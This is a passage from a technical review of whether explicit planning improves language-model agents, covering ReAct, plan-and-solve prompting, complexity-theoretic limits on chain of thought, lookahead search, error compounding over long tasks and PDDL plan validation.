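# Whether planning improves language-model agents on complex tasks, with SQL and repository-level coding planners as examples

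## What planning means for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a task and chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Planning means settling on several actions before taking them. An agent can write out a whole sequence of steps at the start and work through it, or it can choose one step at a time based on the results so far. It is hard to test whether a written plan improves the outcome, because plans tend to come with other help, such as a stronger model, more computation, better information about the material or a check on the answer.

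OpenAI's *Prompting*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, describes the basic loop, in which the program calls the model, performs the actions indicated in its output, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. Most actions are tool calls, structured requests from the model to an outside program such as a database, a search engine, a compiler or a test runner. The model only produces text. The software that executes the calls and returns the results to the model is called the harness.

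Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the same loop in symbols. At step *t* the agent has a context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and it picks the next action according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). Apart from what the model learned in training, the context is all the agent has to go on.

### One task, done twice

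Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a function from `get_price` to `unit_price`. `prices.py` defines the function, `cart.py` calls it by name, and `report.py` calls it indirectly, by joining "get_" and "price" to form its name while the program runs. A test suite covers all three files and stops at the first failure.

| Moment | Step by step | From a written plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent has the request and the name of the defining file, `prices.py`. | The agent has the same. |
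| First action | It renames the definition in `prices.py`. It has seen no callers. | It searches every file for `get_price` and gets two file names, `prices.py` and `cart.py`. |
| Second | It runs the tests. An error points to `cart.py`. | It writes a plan: edit `prices.py`, edit `cart.py`, run the tests. |
| Third | It fixes `cart.py`. It cannot tell whether more files remain. | It edits both files. After each edit it can read off what remains. |
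| Fourth | It runs the tests. An error points to `report.py`. | It runs the tests. An error points to `report.py`, which the plan lacks. |
| Fifth | It fixes `report.py` and runs the tests, which pass. | It adds two steps, fixing `report.py` and testing again, and carries them out. The tests pass. |

In the right-hand column, the planner is the component that writes the plan, and the executor is the one that carries it out. The same model may do both. The test suite is the verifier, a check that is separate from the planner and does not depend on the model's assumptions. Adding the steps for `report.py` after the failed test is replanning.

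The step-by-step agent never has an overview of the remaining work. If the tests had not covered `cart.py`, it would have fixed `report.py`, seen the tests pass and stopped with `cart.py` still broken. The planning agent has an overview from its second action onward, but it is incomplete, and the omission doesn't show until the tests run.

The comparison also makes the plan look more useful than it is, because most of the benefit came from the search. A step-by-step agent could have searched first too, and its context would then have held the same two file names. The plan adds a list that stays in the context and that the executor works through. The default prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of the company's coding models, makes a similar distinction. It instructs the model to decide on all the files it needs and read them together, and to read them one after another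 only where the next file depends on an earlier result. In the rename, an agent can find `cart.py` in advance, but a plain search for the name will not find `report.py`.

### Where the two styles come from

Both styles have a history, and its results come from models that developers have long since replaced. Classical planning programs worked from a formal description of a starting state, a goal, and the available actions, with the conditions and effects of each. They searched for a sequence of actions that led from the start to the goal. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, became a common notation for such descriptions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, point out that someone, often a human expert, has to translate the everyday problem into the notation, and that a few errors in the translation can make the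 whole attempt fail. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, trace the split between planner and executor to feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager program assigned sub-goals to worker programs.

Language models took on the planner's role through a prompting technique. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model given a few worked examples with intermediate reasoning would write out similar reasoning for new problems. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM achieved the best score at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The method did not involve tools or actions.

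ReAct (Yao et al.) brought reasoning into the agent loop by expanding the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", does not change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context and can inform later actions. Thoughts can split a goal into parts, record progress or revise the plan.

The ReAct experiment on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, comes fairly close to a controlled test because the baseline used the same model and the same worked examples with the thoughts deleted. Across six choices of examples, the best run with thoughts completed 71% of 134 games, the worst run with thoughts completed 48%, and the best run without thoughts completed 45%. The model also used its thoughts to recall where household objects are likely to be, so planning alone does not account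 for the gain. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReAct with a Wikipedia tool scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% of chain-of-thought prompting with no tool.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld result to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupt the agent's performance. Resemblance alone cannot explain the gap that Yao and colleagues found, since both sides of their comparison had the same examples. But the resemblance may well mean that the agent used the thoughts as a template to copy, which requires much less than a general ability to plan.

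In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 100 arithmetic problems that GPT-3 had answered after the instruction "Let's think step by step". The model had skipped a step in 12% of them, miscalculated in 7% and misunderstood the problem in 27%. The researchers replaced the instruction with one that told the model to devise a whole plan and then carry it out, and average accuracy on six maths datasets rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, which also told the model to extract the relevant variables and calculate carefully, reached 76.7%. The request for a plan therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.3-point gain, and the rest came with the additional instructions.

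### Explicit plans, chains of thought and implicit planning

Plan-and-solve prompting produces the plan and the reasoning as one stretch of text, so the two are easy to confuse. An explicit plan is a written set of steps, with their order or dependencies, that exists before some or all of the actions it governs. The three-step plan for the rename is explicit because a different model, or a person, could carry it out. A chain of thought is running text that leads to an answer or to the next action. It may contain a plan, but usually no other component reads that plan, and nothing requires the agent to follow it.

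Implicit planning is preparation for later steps without a separate plan. Researchers have looked for it inside the network, mostly in tasks much smaller than a rename. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide it into two stages, forward planning, in which the model forms an internal representation of a word it will produce later, and backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words in between. They tested 23 open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the model's activity at a single point near the end of the first line. The second line then tended to end on the new rhyme, and the words leading up to it also changed. They found implicit planning at every model size they tested.

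Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They studied the Qwen-3 family and tested, for example, whether a model about to name an *accountant* writes "an" because it already represents that word internally. Among the models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently, although the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had the beginnings of the mechanism. When writing couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The two papers differ on how common planning is, perhaps because steering a model shows what it can do with a planted goal but is weaker evidence of how often it forms one unaided. The evidence in both papers concerns a few words of text, so it gives little support for conclusions about planning a sequence of tool calls.

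Learned habit probably matters more for agents. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that when the prompt contains no explicit plan, agents fall back on workflows they learned in training, which are often incomplete or inconsistently applied.

### Why a 2026 reasoning model is not a baseline without planning

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought before it answers, without being prompted to. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for this feature in Claude models, describes how the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the approaches that fail. Developers cannot switch thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI offers no "none" setting for reasoning on GPT-6 Astra, and its guide *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers who used "none" or "minimal" on earlier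 models to use "low". The reasoning also continues during the task. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude can assess each tool result before deciding what to do next, without special configuration.

So a current model that gets the rename task without being told to plan may well work out, before its first edit, that other files call the function and that it should search for them. An outside observer often cannot tell whether it has done so. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the thinking, and on many models it returns no thinking text by default. An experiment that adds a plan to such a model measures what an explicit plan contributes on top of the model's own reasoning. That contribution is worth measuring, but it will tend to be smaller than the value of planning itself.

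OpenAI's advice on planning has changed with its models. GPT-4.1 does not reason before answering, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports that prompting it to plan before each tool call and reflect afterwards raised its pass rate by 4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source code repositories. The prompt also made the model write more at every step, so the figure reflects both planning and additional computation. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, a reasoning model, OpenAI instead tells developers to remove any prompt that asks the model to communicate an upfront plan, because the model may then stop before the work is finished. Yet the guide's default prompt still tells the model to plan and to use a planning tool for all but roughly the easiest quarter of tasks, so a Codex run may well include a plan the user never asked for. OpenAI also recommends a "Plan mode" in Codex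 for complex or ambiguous work.

### Two measures of success

Tests of SQL generation, where a model turns a question into a database query, usually measure execution accuracy. This is the share of generated queries whose results match those of a reference query, even if the wording differs. A wrong query can therefore count as correct by chance. For example, a query that omits the condition "over 30" still returns the right rows if every customer in the database is over 30.

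For changes to code, the usual figure is the resolved rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's change passes all the required tests. If *N* is the number of tasks, both measures have the same form:

score = (number of tasks that pass the check) / *N*.

A partly correct answer scores zero, and the steps taken to reach an answer do not affect the score. The resolved rate also depends on the quality of the tests. If no test exercised `report.py`, a rename that broke that file would still count as resolved. Chen and colleagues warn that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, the source of the Verified set, reflect weak tests or leaked training data.

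### What a fair test holds fixed

A test of planning compares an agent that has a plan with one that does not, and six other things must be the same for both agents.

- Model. If a strong model writes the plan and a weak one executes it, a comparison with the weak model alone measures the strong model's knowledge along with the plan.
- Context. Both agents need the same files, search results and database descriptions. Earlier reasoning belongs here too, since OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 may give worse answers and repeat work when it loses access to it.
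- Tools. OpenAI saw a 2% rise on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4.1 merely from passing the tool descriptions through the proper channel, half the size of the effect it reported for planning.
- Retries. An agent that may replan after a failure gets a second attempt, and the agent without a plan should get one as well.
- Outside checks. In the rename, the tests exposed the third file under both approaches. Had only the planning agent been able to run them, the plan would have taken the credit.
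- Token budget. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget has to include the plan itself and any hidden reasoning, which Anthropic bills as output even when it returns no text.

The token budget can affect accuracy more than planning does. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer each GSM8K problem ten times and took the majority answer. The plain step-by-step prompt scored 70.7% this way, while their best plan prompt scored about 59% with a single answer. When both prompts used ten answers, the plan prompt led by three points.

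Some planning systems include a search or a verifier by design, and removing these to match a simple baseline would change the system being tested. A researcher can instead give the baseline the same search and verifier, so that the two systems differ only in whether they use a plan.

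## Formal reasons to expect planning to help

Theory gives some reason to expect an agent to do better if it works out later steps before it acts. A model that must answer immediately can do only a limited amount of sequential computation. An action that looks good on its own can still fail to lead to a solution. Over a long task, even a small error rate makes failure nearly certain unless something catches the errors. Each argument depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook and supports a broader range of methods than writing a plan.

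### Serial computation

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes every position of the input at the same time, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. A model with a hundred layers therefore has no obvious way to carry out a thousand operations, each depending on the last, before it produces a token.

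Complexity theory describes this kind of limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates may compute NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer without intermediate tokens cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰ if the number of bits in its internal arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input length. The basic method is to replace each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and then stack the circuits.

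TC⁰ includes useful problems, such as counting and modular addition. Working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps is easy to do one swap at a time, but complexity theorists widely conjecture that problems of this kind lie outside TC⁰, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Deciding whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another probably lies outside it too. A coding agent faces that problem when it needs to know whether a change to one function can affect another through a chain of calls. Both exclusions are conjectural, because nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

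Intermediate tokens loosen the limit because each one goes back into the input, and the next pass through the layers can build on it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve if it writes on the order of *t*(*n*) tokens before its answer, where *n* is the length of the input. Then

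TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*),

where TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, can solve with that many steps or that many cells of memory. They also proved that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly *t*(*n*)² + *n*² steps.

The left-hand inclusion comes from a construction in which each token records one step of the Turing machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current tape position, the transformer adds up the recorded movements, finds the machine's last visit to that position, and retrieves what the machine wrote there.

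| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups; at most the context-sensitive languages |
| About *n*² | Also whether one point of a directed graph leads to another |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

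A logarithmic number of tokens therefore adds very little. For the softmax attention that real models use, Kolaitis and Sengupta list an even tighter bound, which keeps such a transformer inside TC⁰. Intuitively, an alphabet of two symbols gives only *n* different strings of log₂ *n* tokens, so a wide circuit can check all of them in parallel instead of producing them one after another. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20. A one-line plan may well be in this range, whereas a plan that tracks every file in a repository is closer to the linear case.

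Until recently it was unclear whether each further increase in the number of tokens also adds power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it does, at least from linear length upwards. For any reasonable function *r*(*n*) ≥ *n* and any ε > 0,

CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+ε)).

So a transformer can solve some problems with *n*^1.01 tokens that no transformer can solve with a number of tokens proportional to *n*. Unlike the comparison between no tokens and linearly many, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

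The proof starts from a coarse version of the result. Known simulations place CoT(*r*) inside TIME(*r*³), and TIME(*r*⁹) inside CoT(*r*⁹). The classical time hierarchy theorem says that TIME(*r*⁹) is strictly larger than TIME(*r*³), so *r*⁹ tokens can solve problems that *r* tokens cannot. To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues suppose, for contradiction, that *r*^(1+ε) tokens solve no more problems than *r* tokens. They take a problem solvable with *r*^(1+2ε) tokens and pad its input with asterisks, which makes the same number of tokens smaller relative to the input length. By the supposition, some transformer solves the padded problem with even fewer tokens. Another transformer can then take the original input, write the asterisks itself and continue in the same way. Hence *r*^(1+2ε) tokens also solve no more problems than *r* tokens, and repeating the argument doubles ε each time until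 it contradicts the coarse version. The method does not work below linear length, where the question remains open.

These theorems are about idealised machines. The constructions assume that each part of the attention mechanism spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions, and they change how the layers mask and rescale their inputs. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas a real model has a bounded context window. They indicate what sort of task will become hard, but not the number of files at which that happens.

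A bigger gap is that the positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Li and colleagues report somewhat reassuring experiments. They trained transformers on synthetic data for modular addition, which is in TC⁰, and for three serial tasks that probably are not: composing permutations, repeated squaring, and computing the output of a given circuit. On the serial tasks, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. But these tasks were narrow and had plentiful training data, unlike planning a change to unfamiliar code.

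The extra tokens also don't have to form a plan. In the Turing machine construction they are a log of work in progress, and in the hierarchy proof many of them are asterisks. Li and colleagues also cite earlier findings that worked examples with incorrect reasoning steps can still improve a model's answers. An agent that reasons before every action gets serial computation too, and a 2026 reasoning model gets plenty of it without being asked for a plan. An agent can also get around the limit by using a program that traces function calls to find the path. The computation argument is a good reason to let a model write before it answers, but not a reason to prefer planning everything first over planning one step at a time.

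It matters that the tokens come in sequence. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones. In their task, the model sees a graph with two disconnected parts and must decide which of two targets is in the same part as the starting point. If TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable in logarithmic memory, one chain of polynomial length can solve every case, while a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance. This is because each short chain is a TC⁰ computation and the majority vote adds only one more layer of gates, so the whole procedure is still in TC⁰.

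They obtained more precise numbers from a simplified model in which each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of one point. If the graph consists of two separate paths of length 100, 99 lookups are enough to answer the question. With 49 or fewer, accuracy is exactly one half, and no number of votes improves it. Real chains of thought need not follow this model, but tests of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a harder kind of graph gave similar results. Making up for a small cut in the length of the chain could require a large increase in the number of votes.

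One training result complicates the case for neat plans. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on several styles of chain of thought, each containing a complete route from the start to the target. Some styles were so short that the models trained on them barely beat guessing. A finished route is in effect a plan, and a model that has to write one immediately has no room to search for it.

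### Greedy choice and lookahead

Lookahead means judging an action by simulating what would follow from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning lacks lookahead and amounts to greedy choice. In their model, an agent in state *s* picks an action *a*, which leads to a new state *T*(*s*, *a*) and earns a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over *H* steps. A greedy agent always picks the action with the highest local score *û*(*s*, *a*), which measures how plausible the action looks now and need not reflect what happens later.

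Suppose a test fails with an error in `cart.py`, but the fault is in a function in `prices.py`. The agent has two actions left and cannot undo the first.

| First action | Local score | Reward now | Reward after the second action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the line in `cart.py` that raised the error | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open `prices.py` | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy agent patches `cart.py` and earns no reward. An agent that simulates both branches to the end compares a total reward of 0 + 0 for patching `cart.py` with 0 + 10 for opening `prices.py`, so it opens `prices.py`.

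Wang and colleagues turn this pattern into three propositions.

- Whenever the local score ranks one action above another, there is an environment in which the greedy agent's return is 0 and the best possible return is at least *M*, for any *M* and any horizon of two or more steps.
- Beam search, which keeps the *B* best partial sequences instead of one, does not fix this. With *B* + 1 attractive decoys at the first step, the search discards the only good branch before its reward comes into view.
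- In some environments every agent that relies only on local scores earns nothing, while an agent with one step of lookahead earns the maximum.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the comparison favors the lookahead agent. That agent simulates with the true transition function and adds up the true rewards, while the greedy agent has only *û*, and the proof can use an environment in which *û* is misleading. If *û*(*s*, *a*) were instead the total return available after taking *a*, the scores in the example would be 0 and 10, and the greedy agent would open `prices.py`, still choosing one action at a time and simulating nothing. If the lookahead agent had a faulty simulator that swapped the two outcomes, it would patch `cart.py`. So the propositions show the value of knowing the consequences of an action. Lookahead is one way to get that knowledge, but it depends on an accurate simulator.

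Limited lookahead can fail in the same way. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that counts only the next *k* rewards can fall short of the best return by at least *R* × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋, where *H* is the number of steps and *R* is the largest single reward. With 21 steps and *k* = 3, that is 5*R*. In the worst case, each reward lies one step beyond what the agent can foresee. The appendix counts depth differently from the third proposition, whose "one step" of lookahead includes both the immediate reward and the next. Under the appendix's definition this is *k* = 2, and an agent with *k* = 1 would fail in the example just as the greedy one does.

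The experiments compare the methods more fairly than the proofs do. The researchers used question answering over knowledge graphs, in which an agent starts at one entity and follows relations to reach the answer. Each question came with part of the graph that was guaranteed to contain a correct path. They tested four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, in two existing agent frameworks, and changed only how the agent chose its next move. They compared greedy choice, beam search, a two-step lookahead and their own method, FLARE.

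FLARE builds a search tree from the current state. A language model proposes up to eight actions at each point, and the method runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. It directs these simulations to branches with a high average result so far and to branches it has rarely tried. A language model then scores each simulated path as a whole, and the score counts towards the average for every action on the path, including the first. The agent takes whichever first action has the best average, discards the rest and searches again from the new state.

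| Average accuracy over eight setups (%) | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons and practically tied it in the sixth. Extra computation alone does not explain the gains, because on CWQ and WebQSP beam search and simple lookahead stopped improving as their token budgets grew, while FLARE kept improving.

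The researchers also measured how often each method chose a trap, a first move that scores well locally but leads away from the answer. Greedy choice did so 55.6% of the time, beam search 71.9%, lookahead 23.6% and FLARE 17.8%. The high rates for greedy choice and beam search partly follow from the definition, since a trap had to rank near the top on the local score. A more informative test forced the first move. All the strategies did about equally well after a correct first move, and all failed after a trap. In this setting, then, most of the benefit of lookahead comes from choosing the right first move.

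Some of the gain may come from extra information rather than from planning. All the agents worked with the same graph, but the lookahead agents examined parts of it two or three moves away before they chose. In a knowledge graph, simulating a move only means reading more of the graph. An obvious control would be to show the greedy agent the same part of the graph and let it choose once, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. FLARE also judges whole paths with a language model, while simple lookahead adds up step scores, so the difference between those two reflects a change of judge as well as a deeper search. Outside such a graph, the true consequences of a move are harder to find out. A coding agent can do so by trying an edit in a copy of the repository and running the tests, as some agents do when they search, but otherwise it has to rely on its own predictions.

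It is also doubtful that "reasoning" should be modelled as greedy choice. That model fits an agent that rates each option on its immediate appeal, but a chain of thought can work through what would happen after each option, and reasoning models do try out approaches and drop the ones that fail. Rewarding a model for the final outcome of a task can also make its preference for an action reflect long-term value, much like the improved score in the example.

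The paper's results on ALFWorld, a household text game, support this. ReAct with GPT-4o mini completed 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without any search at run time. With 200 tasks per method, the difference between FLARE and the trained model is less than one task. Wang and colleagues say the trained model does some lookahead, which seems right but weakens their sharp distinction between reasoning and planning. None of the models in the knowledge-graph tests was a reasoning model, so the size of those gains is little evidence of how much FLARE would add to a current one.

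FLARE does not write an explicit plan. It commits to one action and then searches again, because early misjudgements would persist through a whole sequence chosen using noisy scores. Another tree search, which did commit to its full sequence, completed 73.5% of the ALFWorld tasks. If anything, the lookahead argument supports thinking several steps ahead while remaining ready to revise the plan.

### Errors over many steps

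Suppose a task takes *n* steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, given that it got all the earlier ones right. If a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of success is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate per step to 0.1% raises the longer task's success rate to about 37%, so an agent with one-tenth the error rate can complete a task ten times as long with about the same probability.

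The formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it can notice and repair its mistakes. In the rename from `get_price` to `unit_price`, both agents missed `report.py` but recovered when the tests failed. But the formula may overestimate success on long tasks, since *p* tends to fall as the context fills up. Splitting the work can help, because each step then needs only a small part of the context.

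*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea to an extreme. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that had to produce the whole list of moves did well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

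The new system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER makes several independent calls for the same move and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

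The effect of the voting is easy to derive if the right answer, with probability *p*, competes against a single wrong one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with *x* + *k* votes to *x*. Its probability is *p*^(*x*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*x*. Exchange right and wrong votes and the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^(*x*+*k*). The second probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times the first, whatever *x* is. So this is also the ratio of wrong decisions to right ones overall, and the chance of a right decision is

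1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*),

which is the formula that Meyerson and colleagues give. When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong decision is very nearly ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.99 over 1,048,575 steps, this works out as follows.

| Required lead *k* | Wrong decisions per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically 0 |
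| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

One extra vote turns probable failure into near-certain success, using about four calls per step. The required lead grows logarithmically with the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead only one or two votes larger.

The researchers used *k* = 3 and aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect run, which by the formula requires an error rate below about 0.36% per step. They measured a rate of around 0.1% for responses of normal length, which gives a 99.9% chance of success. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

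All this assumes that repeated attempts at a step fail independently and that the right answer is the most likely one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one only 23% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. One such step in a million would probably make the whole run fail. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independence would predict.

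The worst case was step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. In the sampled wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and made the same illegal move. Those votes split between two answers only because the model put the moved disk at different ends of the list.

To limit such errors, the system discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. The program that read the responses also rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. This check acts as a small verifier, and its contribution is separate from those of the decomposition and the voting.

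The researchers supplied both the decomposition and the strategy, so no part of the million-step run required the model to plan. They defined a step as one move and put the strategy into every prompt: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. They say they wanted to test execution separately from the insight needed to find a strategy. They add that models most often suggest this same strategy when they are not given one.

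The run does show why small steps are useful. Voting on long stretches of work is impractical because, at 99% accuracy per move, a stretch of 1,000 moves comes out right about once in 23,000 attempts, and a vote needs several correct copies. With one move per step, almost every answer is correct, so the votes usually agree. Each call still starts from the position the previous one returned, so the limit that Mirtaheri and colleagues found for voting over short, separate chains does not apply.

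This method is harder to apply to software. Two correct edits to the same function will rarely match character for character, so voting would need a looser test of agreement, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest a language model could provide. A coding agent also seldom knows all the steps at the start.

In a small follow-up experiment, GPT-4.1 mini planned the decomposition itself. It split each multiplication problem into two simpler parts, split those again up to a fixed depth, and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, beating a single call to the model in both cases. However, arithmetic is unusually easy to break into parts.

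A plan written by a model can be wrong. Let *q* be the probability that it is right, and suppose that a wrong plan always ruins the task. If a right plan raises reliability per step from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the probability of success over *n* steps goes from *p*₀ⁿ to *q* × *p*₁ⁿ. Over 100 steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% would raise success from 37% to 61% if the plan were always right, so planning helps only if *q* is above about 60%. On longer tasks the threshold is lower, but a right plan is presumably also harder to write. None of the theorems constrains *q*, so researchers have to measure it. Formal planning problems are a natural place to start because a program can check every plan.

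## Whether models can write valid plans

PDDL, the notation for classical planning problems, splits each problem into two files. A domain file defines the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal, which is the set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the agent takes it and the goal is true after the last action.

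### Three blocks on a table

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks one at a time. A block is clear if nothing stands on it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up *x* | *x* is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds *x* |
| put-down *x* | The hand holds *x* | *x* is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
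| stack *x* *y* | The hand holds *x*; *y* is clear | *x* is on *y* and clear; *y* is not clear; the hand is empty |
| unstack *x* *y* | *x* is on *y* and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds *x*; *y* is clear |

Suppose block C stands on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that deals with the two halves of the goal in that order might write:

1. unstack C A
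2. put-down C
3. pick-up A
4. stack A B
5. pick-up B
6. stack B C

A validator keeps a list of the facts that currently hold and updates it after each action. Here the first four steps pass and achieve half of the goal. Step 5 fails because A now stands on B, so B is not clear. The plan becomes valid if steps 5 and 6 come before steps 3 and 4.

Most researchers check plans with a program called VAL. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) wrote their own validator for *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. It checks that every line is a well-formed action, that its preconditions hold, and that the final state satisfies the goal. A plan that fails any check scores zero. The validator needs no reference answer, so it accepts any plan that works. A validator can also catch mistakes that experts miss. The same paper illustrates a planning problem with three blocks on the table and gives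 "stack a on b" as a complete plan. Under the four actions above, a validator would reject that plan because the hand has to pick up *a* first.

### The 2024 case against planning by language models

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". In their view, a model retrieves something that resembles plans in its training data rather than working out how the actions affect one another.

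Much of their evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems that some of them had built for testing language models. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, one of the easier domains, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems without a worked example, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model, solved 356. In Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, no model solved more than one problem without an example. The change doesn't affect a classical planner, which ignores the meaning of names.

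GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring puzzles when it reviewed its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them.

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that many researchers who reported that models could plan had mistaken knowledge about planning for plans that someone could carry out. A model can write a plausible outline for a wedding, but nobody notices the conflicts in it unless someone carries it out. In the three-block problem, a model may know all four actions and still put A on B too early. Models did better when Kambhampati's group relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another.

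They also argued from theory that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning. This holds for a single token, but a model can do more computation by generating intermediate tokens before it answers, so it was important to test whether chain-of-thought prompting helped in practice.

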